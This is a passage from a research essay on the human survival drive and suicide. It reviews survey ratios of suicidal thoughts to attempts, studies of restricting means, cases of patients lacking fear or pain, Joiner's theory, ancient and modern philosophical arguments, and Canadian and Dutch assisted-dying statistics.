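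Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues compare these results with several other surveys. For each survey, dividing attempts by thoughts gives a crude ratio that will usually be somewhat higher than the true transition rate, for the same reason as in France.

| Survey | Thoughts in past year | Attempts in past year | Attempts ÷ thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2021 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 12% |
| France, 2024 | 5.2% | 0.4% | 8% |
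| Germany, 2024 | 6.0% | 0.6% | 10% |
| United States, 2024 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Europe, pooled studies from 2008 to 2017 | 3.6% | 0.6% | 17% |

The questions differed between surveys, and a change of 0.1 percentage points in the attempt rate would move any of these ratios by two or three points, but all of them are well below half.

Over a lifetime, the German ratio is much higher, at 27%. The yearly ratio is the share of people with suicidal thoughts in the past year who also attempted suicide in that year, while the lifetime ratio covers thoughts and attempts at any time in a person's life. Someone who has suicidal thoughts in several different years is at risk in each of them, so a safeguard that nearly always prevents an attempt in one year can still fail in another. If each such year carried an independent risk of 7.7%, a person with five of them would have a 33% chance of at least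 one attempt.

The risk probably does not build up so steadily. Jollant and Leon list three studies that followed people with suicidal thoughts. In an American study, 15.7% attempted suicide within one year, compared with 12.2% within three years in a Dutch study and 10.3% within 13 years in a Baltimore study. The studies used different methods, and the Baltimore estimate is very imprecise. But if each further year added the same risk, the longest study should have found by far the highest rate. The pattern makes more sense if the danger is concentrated in certain people, or in a fairly short period after the thoughts begin.

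Lifetime figures are also less reliable, because people forget or choose not to tell. Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues cite a long-term study in which a third of the people who had once reported a suicide attempt no longer reported it when asked again. In a review of 19 samples, 47% of people answered inconsistently about suicidal thoughts and 42% about attempts. In the German panel, older adults reported fewer lifetime thoughts and attempts than young adults, although they had lived longer. Younger generations may really have had a harder time, but poor recall and older people's reluctance to disclose probably account for some of the difference.

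Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues estimate from the panel that about 399,000 adults in Germany attempted suicide in the past year, plus or minus roughly 100,000. Germany registered 10,372 suicides in 2024, so about 38 people survived an attempt for each person who died. The French figures for 2021, 500 and 13, give the same ratio, while WHO's worldwide estimate is more than 20. Survival depends on chance, rescue and medical care as well as on hesitation, so these ratios do not measure the survival drive directly.

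### Why suicidal thoughts predict so little

Suicidal thoughts are common among people who die by suicide, but they are a poor predictor of who will. Jollant and Leon cite a meta-analysis of 71 studies, which found that between 0.3% and 3.9% of people with suicidal thoughts went on to die by suicide (the positive predictive value). Researchers had earlier recorded such thoughts in between 22% and 46% of the people who died by suicide (the sensitivity).

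The low predictive value follows largely from how rare suicide is, as Gaffney and colleagues point out, and needs no explanation in terms of evolved defences. Even if all 13 of the people who died in the French example had been among the 4,200 with suicidal thoughts, only 0.3% of the 4,200 would have died. (A low number does not mean that a person's suicidal thoughts can safely go without a response. They are a sign of suffering, and the person deserves help whatever the odds.)

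The sensitivity matters more for judging the survival drive. More than half of the people who died had not reported suicidal thoughts when last asked. Some will have hidden them, and others may have developed them only later, perhaps shortly before they died. A transition rate excludes all these people because it covers only those who report such thoughts. It may therefore make the drive look more dependable than it is, especially against impulses that come on fast.

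### After an attempt

Most people who harm themselves do not die by suicide in the next ten years, which suggests that an attempt does not usually mean the survival drive has been lost for good. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, combined studies of people who had gone to a hospital or another health service after harming themselves. They estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within one year, 3.9% within five years and 4.2%, or about 1 in 25, within ten years.

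About 96% of these patients had not died by suicide ten years later. But 1.6% died by suicide in the first year, which is 1,600 per 100,000, compared with a world rate of about 9 per 100,000. Whatever keeps most of these patients from suicide is therefore much less effective than it is in other people. The first-year risk was higher for men (2.7%) than for women (1.2%), and 16.3% of patients harmed themselves again without dying.

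These studies are limited evidence about the drive for three reasons. Many of them included people who had harmed themselves without wanting to die, which probably makes the risk look lower than it is for those who did want to. The estimates for one, five and ten years come from different sets of studies, so the small rise from 3.9% at five years to 4.2% at ten does not prove that the danger nearly disappears after five years. The patients had all received some care, whereas in the German panel 54% of people who had ever attempted suicide had no contact with a hospital, a helpline or the police over their most recent attempt.

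In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden of the University of California, Berkeley, traced 515 people whom police or others had stopped from attempting suicide at a single public place between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, though many had had decades to try again. Seiden took this as evidence against the common belief that a person stopped in one place will simply go to another.

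Seiden's study is now a standard argument for prevention, but it cannot show what would have happened to these people if nobody had stepped in. Those who were stopped may already have been hesitating. Being stopped also brought them to the attention of police, families and doctors, any of whom may have helped. He relied on death certificates, which can miss people who have moved away and can list a suicide as an accident. The study does show that people whose intention was strong enough to bring them to the point of acting usually didn't die by suicide later.

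### When the means are out of reach

Laws and building works sometimes make a means of suicide harder to reach for a whole population at once. Researchers can then compare total suicides before and after, instead of studying only people who happened to be stopped. If most people who die by suicide had a settled intention, they would find another way and the total would stay the same, so a fall in the total means that at least some people did not turn to another method.

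*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies in 32 countries. The clearest evidence of a fall in total suicides concerned bans on a class of highly lethal products. In the better studies, overall suicide rates fell by 7% to 45%. Some of those studies accounted for trends that began before the ban, so the fall they found was not just the continuation of an earlier decline.

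Other measures had less clear effects. One was studied in 13 countries. Deaths by the restricted means fell, but deaths by other means rose in eight countries, fell in two and stayed the same in three. Some people had probably switched to other means. Steeg and colleagues also rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or had not listed the studies they left out. These faults make a review harder to check but don't make it wrong. The figures of 7% to 45% come from a review with a high rating.

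A fall in total suicide deaths does not by itself show that people changed their minds. Some may have attempted suicide by a less lethal means and survived, in which case the ban saved their lives even though their survival drive had still failed. Others may have put off an attempt until the crisis passed. Counting attempts as well as deaths would help distinguish these explanations, but few of the studies did so.

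Barriers at places where many people have died by suicide come closer to testing the effect of delay, because every other means remains as available as before. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of 16 such places, all in high-income countries. It reports incidence rate ratios (IRRs), which divide the suicide rate after an intervention by the rate before it, so 1 means no change. Where restricting access was the only intervention, the ratios were as follows.

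| Deaths compared | IRR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the place itself | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At similar places nearby | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At similar places further away | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At places of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| By the same means anywhere in the area | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| By other means | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

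Deaths at the sites fell by 91%, and deaths by the same means across the wider area fell by 23%. The wider figure would not have fallen if everyone had gone to another site of the same kind. An earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers found an increase at other sites, but that result depended heavily on one study, whose researchers found no such increase after a longer follow-up.

The ratio for all suicides, 0.97, does not show whether people switched to other means, because places like these account for too few suicides to change the total much. In Australia, their share is about 1%. Imagine a region with 1,000 suicides a year, 10 of them at one such place. A barrier that prevents nine deaths there would reduce the total to 991 if nobody switched to other means, and leave it at 1,000 if everybody did. The confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.14 corresponds to 830 to 1,140 deaths,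 a range that includes both totals. The ratio for other means, 1.04, has the same weakness. The studies are therefore good evidence that most people did not go to a similar place, but they do not show how many switched to other means.

Together with Seiden's study, this makes it likely that an obstacle and some time are enough to keep many people alive. Some attempts follow only minutes of thought, as in the Chinese survey that Humphrey cites, and an intention that forms so quickly might well fade quickly too. A barrier doesn't give people a new reason to live, so if they live because of one, the reasons and fears they already had must have been enough once the moment had passed.

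That need not mean the survival drive grew stronger again. In the invented model from the first section, an agent acts when it expects relief worth 160 and has 150 weighing against acting. If the pain eases and the expected relief drops to 120, the agent refuses, although its drive has not changed. An obstacle that delays it until then saves its life. Death counts cannot show whether the drive recovers or the motive fades, so researchers would have to measure fear and distress repeatedly in the same people during a crisis.

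## People with little fear or pain: clinical evidence on what the drive adds

Disease can remove fear or pain and leave a person able to reason, so people who have lost one or the other give some idea of what each contributes to survival. The best studied of these few people is an American woman whom researchers call S.M. She has Urbach-Wiethe disease, an inherited condition with about 400 reported cases since 1929 (Johnson 2015, *No Fear*). Mineral deposits have replaced the cells of her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that helps trigger fear.

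### Patient S.M.

*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten S.M., who was then 44 and scored in the normal range on tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception. For years she had told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But at an exotic pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, despite an employee's repeated warnings that they could bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She explained that she was overcome with curiosity.

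S.M. knew that the animals were dangerous and said she wanted to avoid them, but she did not hold back. In a haunted house she walked ahead of five strangers, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and rated her fear at zero throughout. She found frightening films entertaining, though she said most people would probably find them scary. Other films made her laugh or shout in disgust, so she could still feel other emotions. For three months she also recorded her feelings in an electronic diary when prompted at random moments. Her fear ratings stayed at the bottom of the scale, and of the 50 words she rated, "fearless" had the highest average.

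S.M. has been in serious danger more often than most people. Attackers have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, she nearly died in an act of domestic violence, and people have threatened to kill her more than once. Police reports support her account. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them contributed to this history, and they call the amygdala's role in promoting survival "indispensable". That conclusion is too strong to rest on one person's life, especially since S.M. lives in a poor area with a lot of crime and they did not compare her with neighbours whose brains were undamaged. National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* also mentions that she had reached middle age and had three children.

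Daniel Tranel, the psychologist who first diagnosed S.M., told Johnson that she can reason her way through a dangerous situation on paper and can take advice about it. She does not act on that reasoning when she meets such a situation in the street. She does keep out of the way of cars. Tranel thinks this is because she was normal until about adolescence and had by then learned which basic situations cause harm.

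The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that S.M. is as fearless as this suggests. In *Patient SM*, Barrett writes that S.M. avoids doctors and dentists because she had intense pain on earlier visits, and obeys the law because she fears getting into trouble. If so, S.M. can learn to avoid some harms, which qualifies Tranel's statement that she does not learn from dangerous encounters. Barrett adds that S.M.'s brain has abnormalities outside the amygdala, including in part of the prefrontal cortex, and that the scientists who study her help her with money and daily life. Other people's caution probably helps keep her safe.

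### Panic that starts inside the body

In 2013 researchers tested S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage on a threat from inside the body, rather than one they could see or hear, such as a snake or a mugger. Each woman took one breath of a gas mixture that causes a brief feeling of suffocation. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that all three panicked, gasped for air and tried to pull off their masks, while only 3 of 12 healthy participants panicked. The women's panic surprised John Wemmie, the senior researcher, whose earlier work had shown that the amygdala in mice can detect the gas and produce fear.

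Researchers at the University of Iowa suggest that a healthy amygdala may even hold panic back. If amygdala damage had no effect on panic, the chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked would be about 4%. This evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because two of the three patients are identical twins and their results are not fully independent.

Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, tested the twins again with a drug that acts like adrenaline. Both became anxious, but only one panicked, compared with 4 of 15 healthy women. The twin who did not panic reported no breathlessness, whereas every healthy woman reported some. The twins have the same genes and the same pattern of damage, so neither can explain this difference between them. They also cite a patient with amygdala damage who developed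 repeated panic attacks with a fear of dying, not triggered by a drug or gas.

Part of the survival drive therefore works without the amygdala, and that part can be very strong. The invented model in the first section included a part of the drive that works whatever a person believes about death. Panic at suffocation is a good candidate for that part, since it responds to signals from the body. But the patients showed no fear until they had taken the breath, whereas many of the healthy participants began to sweat, and their hearts sped up, just before they took it. People mostly weigh an argument before they act, so panic that starts only after the danger has begun doesn't help them at that stage.

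### Trust in strangers

S.M.'s lack of fear also affects how she sees other people. *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* (2007) reports that two experienced psychologists who knew nothing about her history interviewed her, and both noticed that she lacked a normal sense of distrust and danger. They admired her resilience, and neither thought she had a psychiatric disorder.

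Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio (1998), in *The human amygdala in social judgment*, asked three people with complete damage to both amygdalas to judge photographs of strangers. All three rated the strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people did. The difference was largest for the faces that healthy people trusted least. The three judged people normally from written descriptions.

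That last result makes it harder to say whether such patients would be easy to manipulate. Hearing that a man has cheated other people should change their opinion of him, but if they only meet him, they may feel no reluctance to go along with him. Similarly, they can assess a persuader's words but may not feel wary of the persuader in person. Some of the distrust they lack would have been misplaced, since a face is poor evidence of honesty, but hesitation is still useful if it gives someone time to find out more.

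Researchers have looked for the same weakness in games played for money. In the trust game, a player decides how much to send to another player, the amount grows before it arrives, and the other player decides how much to return. Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* reports that people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of the amygdala, tend to send much more than others do, even to partners who give nothing back. In one such experiment, the patients neither expected more money back nor thought the other players more trustworthy, so excessive trust does not seem to explain their generosity. The article suggests instead that they cannot adjust their generosity to the social situation. Someone who keeps paying a cheat is easy to exploit whatever the reason, but correcting these patients' beliefs about the cheat would not be enough to stop them.

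All these experiments used photographs or modest sums of money. None tested whether amygdala damage makes people easier to persuade to risk or give up their lives.

### Why the patients differ

Damage to only part of the amygdala can make some defensive reactions stronger. In *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape*, Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues (2018) studied five South Africans whose Urbach-Wiethe disease had damaged only the basolateral part. An image on a screen rushed towards them, and they could avoid an electric shock to the wrist by pressing a button fast enough. While they waited for an attack that they had about an even chance of escaping, a sudden noise startled them more than it did 14 healthy people, and they reacted as strongly as if escape were impossible.

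When researchers temporarily silenced the basolateral amygdala in rats, the rats froze more and escaped less often. Terburg and colleagues conclude that this region helps an animal stop freezing and run. More fear therefore doesn't always mean more protection, and a single number for the drive's strength, like S in the invented model, leaves out whether the reaction suits the danger.

The age at which the amygdala is damaged may also affect fear. Amaral, Capitanio and colleagues (2003), in *The amygdala*, found that monkeys damaged as adults reached for food beside a rubber snake and then touched the snake, which normal monkeys never did. They also approached unfamiliar monkeys without the usual period of wariness. Monkeys damaged at two weeks old also showed little fear of rubber snakes, but they were more afraid of unfamiliar monkeys than normal monkeys were. The researchers did not know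 which part of the brain produced this fear.

About half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in faces normally, according to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that people whose damage came later in life still recognise it, unlike S.M. One possible reason is that the amygdala is needed to learn what fear looks like but not to remember it. In *Living without an Amygdala* (2016), a book about these patients and animal studies, Amaral and Adolphs warn that a damaged brain reorganises itself. S.M.'s behaviour therefore reflects decades of adjustment as well as the damage itself.

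In a 1969 experiment, researchers removed the amygdala from wild-living rhesus monkeys on the island of Cayo Santiago and returned them to their groups, which drove them out, and many died. Amaral and colleagues explain why such results don't clearly show that losing the amygdala is fatal. The surgery of that period also damaged nerve fibres from other brain regions. Young males often leave their birth group, and monkeys usually reject a male who tries to come back, whether or not he has had surgery. In the later laboratory experiments, which damaged the amygdala more precisely, normal monkeys were friendlier to the affected adults than to others.

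### Life without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel it. Those with one form, called CIPA, also cannot sweat. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that fewer than 300 cases of CIPA are well documented and that, in earlier observations, nearly 20% of affected children died before age three.

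That figure overstates the effect of lacking pain, because children who cannot sweat can also die from overheating. It is also weak evidence about reasoning, since a child under three cannot use knowledge of danger in place of pain. Survival has improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and close monitoring, so other people's vigilance can evidently make up for some of the missing protection.

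Older children are more informative. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development whose mother brought him to hospital with infected wounds on his toes. He had already lost one toe and had scars from earlier injuries. He was old enough to understand that wounds need care, but he had never had pain to make him look after them.

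A younger boy in a Turkish family also had normal understanding but was still injured. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* reports that he had painless burns from hot liquid at 15 months and later several skull fractures. An aunt with the same condition had damaged joints. In CIPA, too, large weight-bearing joints are injured repeatedly and fractures heal slowly, as *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis* explains. Pain normally makes people rest an injured part, and without it they can keep using the part and injure it again.

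Doctors at two Paris hospitals found ten children treated between 2010 and 2024 for bone and joint injuries linked to lost sensation. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* reports that six had congenital insensitivity to pain and four had lost feeling for other reasons, such as a spinal defect. Both groups had similar injuries, which suggests that the loss of feeling causes them, though the other conditions could also weaken bones or affect how a child moves.

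Parents have to provide much of the protection that pain normally would. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* describes how hard this is, because a child may get new wounds while the old ones are healing. Outsiders can also blame the parents for the injuries. *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder* (Mughal and Farhat, 2021) describes a one-year-old boy who arrived with several fractures and had not cried. The first explanation was careless parents, but genetic tests showed that he had CIPA, and a sibling born later had it too. Mughal and Farhat also noted slight learning difficulties, which could make it harder for some children with CIPA to follow safety rules.

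Pain alerts people to injury and motivates them to respond. Someone born without it lacks both the information and the motive, so they could miss a broken bone even if they reasoned perfectly. S.M.'s case is a better test of what the drive adds to reasoning, because she had been warned about the snakes and reached for them anyway. Neither condition shows what happens when someone is tempted to die. People who cannot feel bodily pain also lack one common reason for wanting to die, although they can still suffer emotionally.

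### How experience can weaken the drive

Thomas Joiner, a psychologist at Florida State University, argued in *Why People Die by Suicide* (2005) that experience can weaken the survival drive in people without brain damage. His interpersonal theory distinguishes the wish to die from the ability to act on it. The wish arises when people feel, often mistakenly, that they are a burden on others and that they do not belong. Fear of death and pain still holds back most people who have this wish. Painful and frightening experiences, such as abuse, serious injury, combat or a previous suicide attempt, can gradually reduce that fear and make pain easier to tolerate. Joiner calls the result acquired capability.

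Acquired capability in Joiner's theory corresponds to a weakened S in the invented model. The theory is stricter, because it holds that a potentially lethal attempt requires capability as well as the wish to die, whereas in the model a strong enough motive can outweigh a fully intact drive. Numbness could then have opposite effects on the risk of suicide, because it might reduce both the suffering that makes someone want to die, as Swanepoel and Soper suppose, and the fear that holds the person back.

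The theory also explains why a person with very little fear need not be suicidal. S.M. scored near the bottom on questionnaires about fear, including fear of dying, but according to the theory, low fear adds to the risk of suicide only in someone who wants to die. She also still feels pain, so she would have only part of the capability that Joiner describes.

Carol Chu and colleagues combined 122 samples in a 2017 meta-analysis of Joiner's theory. People who felt like a burden, felt they did not belong and had high capability tended to report more past suicide attempts, as Joiner would predict. But the effect was modest, and other combinations of the same factors predicted risk about equally well. It is also unclear whether capability leads to attempts or results from them. If attempts reduce fear, people who have made several will score high on capability even if it played no part in their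 first attempt. To settle this, researchers would need to measure people's fear before any attempt and follow them over time.

In a 2016 review, Jennifer Ma and colleagues found the best support for the link between feeling like a burden and thinking about suicide, and weaker evidence that the theory's factors work in combination. Heidi Hjelmeland and Birthe Loa Knizek object more broadly that a few factors inside a person cannot explain every suicide, because culture and circumstances matter too. This is a strong objection to a universal theory, but experience could still weaken the survival drive in some people.

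Much of this research relies on asking people who are in no danger how afraid of death they are. S.M. had said for years that she avoided snakes, but she picked one up when she had the chance. Healthy people may be better at predicting their own behaviour, but a questionnaire alone cannot show how much fear they would feel in a crisis.

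## Deaths attributed to philosophical argument and deliberate choice

The best-known story of people dying because of a philosophical argument concerns Hegesias of Cyrene, a Greek philosopher who lived around 300 BC. His school held that pleasure is the good, but he thought life contained more trouble than pleasure. King Ptolemy of Egypt supposedly banned him from lecturing in Alexandria because several of his students had killed themselves, and ancient writers nicknamed him the Death-Persuader. If the story is true, reasoning alone may have overcome the survival drive in several people.

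### Hegesias and his readers

The oldest surviving source is Cicero, who wrote about 250 years later and presented the story as hearsay. In the translation given in Sententiae Antiquae's *Hegesias, The Death-Persuader*, he introduces the king's ban with "it is said" and gives the reason that many listeners had taken their own lives.

In *Students’ Suicide in Ptolemaic Alexandria?* (2017), Pozdnev argues that later writers created the familiar version by misreading this passage. Cicero uses the present tense for Hegesias's arguments because he is describing a book, and the surrounding text is also about books. Valerius Maximus followed Cicero's wording closely, but he was collecting examples of powerful speakers. He left out the book and wrote that the king forbade Hegesias to speak "further", as if the lectures had already begun. He says that Hegesias filled many listeners with a desire to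 die, but he reports no deaths. Plutarch then stated as fact that Hegesias had persuaded many listeners to die, and said they died the same way as a character in the book.

Pozdnev also thinks that Cicero's sentence describes what the king feared might happen, not what had happened. This part of the case is weaker, because the verb form would be normal in any reported speech and, as Pozdnev admits, parallels for this reading are hard to find. The usual translation may well be right, but even then Cicero would be passing on a rumour, without names, a number of deaths or the size of the audience.

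Cicero is a better example of someone who refused to act on the argument. He knew Hegesias's book, his daughter had recently died, and Caesar's rule had ended his public career. He wrote that an earlier death would have spared him evils. Yet he would not go as far as Hegesias, who thought living benefited nobody, and he kept writing until political enemies had him killed two years later. Pozdnev notes that Hegesias did not seem inclined to act on his own argument either.

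Cicero's next example would be clearer evidence if it were reliable. Cleombrotus, who had suffered no misfortune, is said to have killed himself after reading a book by Plato, but the source is a poem by Callimachus. Scholars usually identify the book as the *Phaedo*, which argues that the soul is immortal, so a reader convinced by it would no longer have thought that death would end his existence. He would also have had to ignore the part in which Socrates cautiously supports the view that suicide is always wrong.

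### Stoic and Jain practice

The Stoic theory of when a person may choose death began with the survival drive. The Stoics held that an animal's first impulse is to preserve itself, and that adult humans govern such impulses by reason. In Cicero's summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is appropriate to stay alive while one's circumstances contain mostly things in accordance with nature, such as health, and it may be appropriate to die when they contain mostly the opposite or one expects that they will. On this view, even foolish and miserable people should stay alive if they have more natural advantages than disadvantages.

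The deaths of two famous Stoics, Cato the Younger and Seneca, provide little evidence about whether Stoicism alone could persuade someone to die, because each man already had a powerful enemy. Cato died in 46 BC after Caesar had defeated his side in a civil war, when he could have gone on living only at Caesar's mercy. According to Plutarch, he spent part of his last night reading Plato on the soul, so beliefs about an afterlife may also have played a part. Seneca's death in AD 65 was coerced, since the emperor Nero ordered it. Stoicism may still have shaped how both men faced death.

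Seneca's earlier life is more informative. He wrote that a wise person lives as long as he ought, not as long as he can. But in one of his letters he recalls a long illness in his youth, when he often felt an urge to end his life. He held back because he thought of his elderly father, who could not have borne the loss. In the invented model from the first section, this concern for his father belongs to L, the things that make living on worthwhile, and not to S, the survival drive.

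Epictetus, another Stoic, described a friend who had decided, for no reason, to die. The friend insisted that people should stand by their decisions. By his own account, Epictetus replied that this applied only to sound decisions, and his argument helped to change the friend's mind, though with some difficulty.

Sallekhana is a Jain religious practice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as intended to hasten death. Under Jain teaching, a person may undertake it only in circumstances such as incurable illness or extreme old age, and should seek a religious teacher's permission and be free of anger and despair. Many Jains deny that it is suicide because the aim is to give up attachment and passion, not to escape life. Critics reply that the person knows death will follow, and they worry about social pressure on the old. In 2015 the High Court of Rajasthan, in India, ruled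 the practice punishable as suicide, but the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within weeks. Because the practice combines reasoning with faith, community approval and usually an approaching death, it cannot show what effect an argument has on its own.

### Can choosing death be rational?

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether suicide is morally permissible or rational. Several of their positions also depend on claims about what motivates people, and evidence can support or undermine those claims.

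In 1975 Richard Brandt answered the old objection that choosing death can never be rational because nobody can compare being alive with being dead. He replied that the comparison is between possible futures, one shorter than the others. On his account, the rational choice is the one a person would make if they made the best use of information and took all their desires into account. Those desires include any desire to survive for its own sake, so Brandt's test gives the survival drive some weight, while a persuader who presents only a balance of pleasures and pains leaves it out.

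The test also depends heavily on forecasts, which depression distorts, as Brandt himself pointed out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's coming years would be worth 100 if they recovered and −20 if they stayed ill. If the chance of recovery is 60%, the expected value is 52. If depression makes them believe the chance is 10%, they calculate −8. The distorted probability alone reverses the answer, and correct reasoning from it cannot fix the mistake, although waiting, treatment or another person's judgement might. A survival drive that does not depend on the forecast is most useful in such cases.

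Spinoza denied that anyone destroys themselves freely. In his *Ethics* (1677), he argued that each thing strives to continue in existence, so only external causes can destroy it. He cited Seneca, whom a tyrant's command forced to die, and added that hidden causes can also alter a person's body and imagination until they act against their own nature. This is nearly impossible to test as a claim about motivation, because anyone who seemed to have reasoned their way to death would count as the victim of a hidden cause. So would anyone Hegesias had convinced, since his words came from outside. A weaker version, that the wish to live should return if the outside cause goes away, can be tested. The follow-up studies of people prevented from attempting suicide fit this version, but they also fit other explanations.

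David Hume wrote that our natural horror of death is such that "small motives will never be able to reconcile us to it", and inferred that anyone who chose to die must have had a grave reason. The low suicide rate gives some support to his claim about our horror of death. His inference is unsafe, because the Chinese survey cited earlier found that some people act after only minutes of thought.

Immanuel Kant objected that a person who destroys themselves for some further aim destroys the source of all moral duty and treats their own humanity as a mere means. This is a claim about what people ought to do, so it can restrain only those who accept it or hold some simpler moral objection. Such objections matter to many people, and they are one of the six kinds of reason in the Reasons for Living Inventory, a questionnaire that Marsha Linehan and colleagues published in 1983. Fear of the act itself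 is another. But a moral objection is a belief, so an argument can attack it directly. A persuader who convinces someone that death is their duty has replaced a moral reason to live with a moral reason to die, and it is harder to turn fear into a reason to die.

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that life consisted largely of futile striving, but he condemned suicide and lived to 72. He argued that a person who wants to die still wants a better life and objects only to the conditions of the present one. This claim about motivation fits the ambivalence that many suicidal people show.

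The suicide of Schopenhauer's follower Philipp Mainländer may be the closest to a clear case of death caused by philosophical argument. Mainländer wrote a book arguing that non-existence was better than existence, and killed himself in 1876, just as it was published. But he had first read Schopenhauer 16 years earlier, so the argument alone does not explain why he died when he did. Biographers also describe a mental breakdown in his last months. It is at least as likely that his suffering made the argument attractive as that the argument made him want to die.

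### Deliberate choice under safeguards

Assisted dying accounts for many more deaths, and doctors have to check that each person understands the decision and has made it freely. In Canada, 16,499 people received it in 2024, or 5.1% of all deaths, according to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025). Those were still the latest national data when Ireland (2026) reviewed the law's first decade in *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada*. Officials record the underlying illness as the cause of death, so the suicide figures in earlier sections exclude these deaths.

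Canadian law has one procedure for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable and a slower one, with more safeguards, for people whose death is not. The percentages below are shares of the requests in each column.

| Outcome in 2024 | All requests | Death foreseeable | Death not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received assisted dying | 16,499 (73%) | 15,767 (77%) | 732 (59%) |
| Died first of another cause | 4,017 (18%) | 3,643 (18%) | 64 (5%) |
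| Ineligible | 1,327 (6%) | 587 (3%) | 321 (26%) |
| Withdrew the request | 692 (3%) | 402 (2%) | 116 (9%) |
| Total | 22,535 | 20,399 | 1,233 |

The first column includes 903 requests that ended before anyone decided which procedure applied, and a person who asked more than once can appear more than once.

Nearly all the people who received assisted dying were close to death. Their median age was 77.9, and 64% of those with a foreseeable death had cancer. Of the 732 whose deaths were not foreseeable, about half had a neurological disease, the most common condition in that group. Most recipients were therefore choosing between dying soon and dying somewhat sooner, with little remaining life to weigh against relief. Their deaths show that a working survival drive can be outweighed after careful thought, but not that it would give way in a healthy person with many years ahead.

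People whose death was not foreseeable withdrew their requests nearly five times as often as people whose death was foreseeable. They had more life to lose, but the slower procedure also gave them longer to reconsider and try other help, and the figures cannot separate these explanations. Of all the people who withdrew and had a recorded reason, 46% had accepted another means of relieving their suffering, and 28% had decided against assisted dying after learning more about it. Some gave more than one reason. Sixty-eight people changed their minds immediately before the procedure.

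More people held back than withdrew their requests. Among those who died of another cause first, 1,661 had never chosen a date, and half of them had lived at least 45 days after asking. Some may have become too ill, but Health Canada cites studies in which approval itself eased patients' distress by giving them a sense of control, even when they were unsure whether they would go ahead.

In every Canadian case of assisted dying in 2024, a doctor or nurse practitioner gave the lethal drug, although most provinces also allow patients to take it themselves. Patients therefore had to consent but did not have to overcome any fear of acting, so assisted dying tests the bodily part of the survival drive less well than the part that weighs reasons. Fear could explain why so few patients choose to take the drug themselves, but so could convenience or frailty.

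Assessors must also check whether outside pressure produced a request. They judged requests involuntary in only 45 cases, about 0.2% of the total. The true number could be higher, since an assessor can stop after finding any one ground for refusal, and subtle pressure is hard to detect. The data are also a poor guide to manipulation because the safeguards are meant to remove cases in which it succeeded.

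In the Netherlands, doctors reported 10,341 euthanasia cases in 2025, up 3.8% from the year before. These made up 5.97% of all deaths, according to the health minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026). Cancer accounted for 54% of the cases in 2024. Cases on psychiatric grounds fell by almost 21% in 2025, according to the Dutch review committees' annual report, Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*. The report has no count of requests that doctors did not grant, so it can't be used to calculate the share that were granted. According to its foreword, the requests not granted may outnumber those that were.

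Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a specialist Dutch clinic, publishes how many euthanasia requests it receives and how many it grants, but it is not typical because it handles cases that patients' own doctors find too complex. Its *2025 in beeld* lists 5,000 requests received and 1,477 granted. On psychiatric grounds, the clinic received 881 requests and granted 125, though not always for the same patients, because an assessment can take more than a year. For psychiatric patients under 30, it received 338 requests and granted 11.

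The clinic also telephoned 352 young people with mental suffering soon after they applied, and 95 of them then withdrew. A nurse who makes these calls says that many had unrealistic expectations and did not meet the criteria, but that most were grateful to tell their story. Some of the 95 may have withdrawn only because they learned that the clinic would turn them down. Even so, Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's figures show that a request can be far from a settled decision.

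### The dispute over suicides without mental disorder

Argument alone could cause a suicide only if some suicides do not result from mental illness. The often-quoted finding that more than 90% of people who died by suicide had symptoms of a disorder comes largely from psychological autopsies, in which researchers interview relatives and read records after a death. Critics doubt that this method can reliably diagnose a person, particularly when the relatives are looking for an explanation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no *known* mental health condition. That figure can overstate the share who had no disorder, because many people with a disorder never receive a diagnosis.

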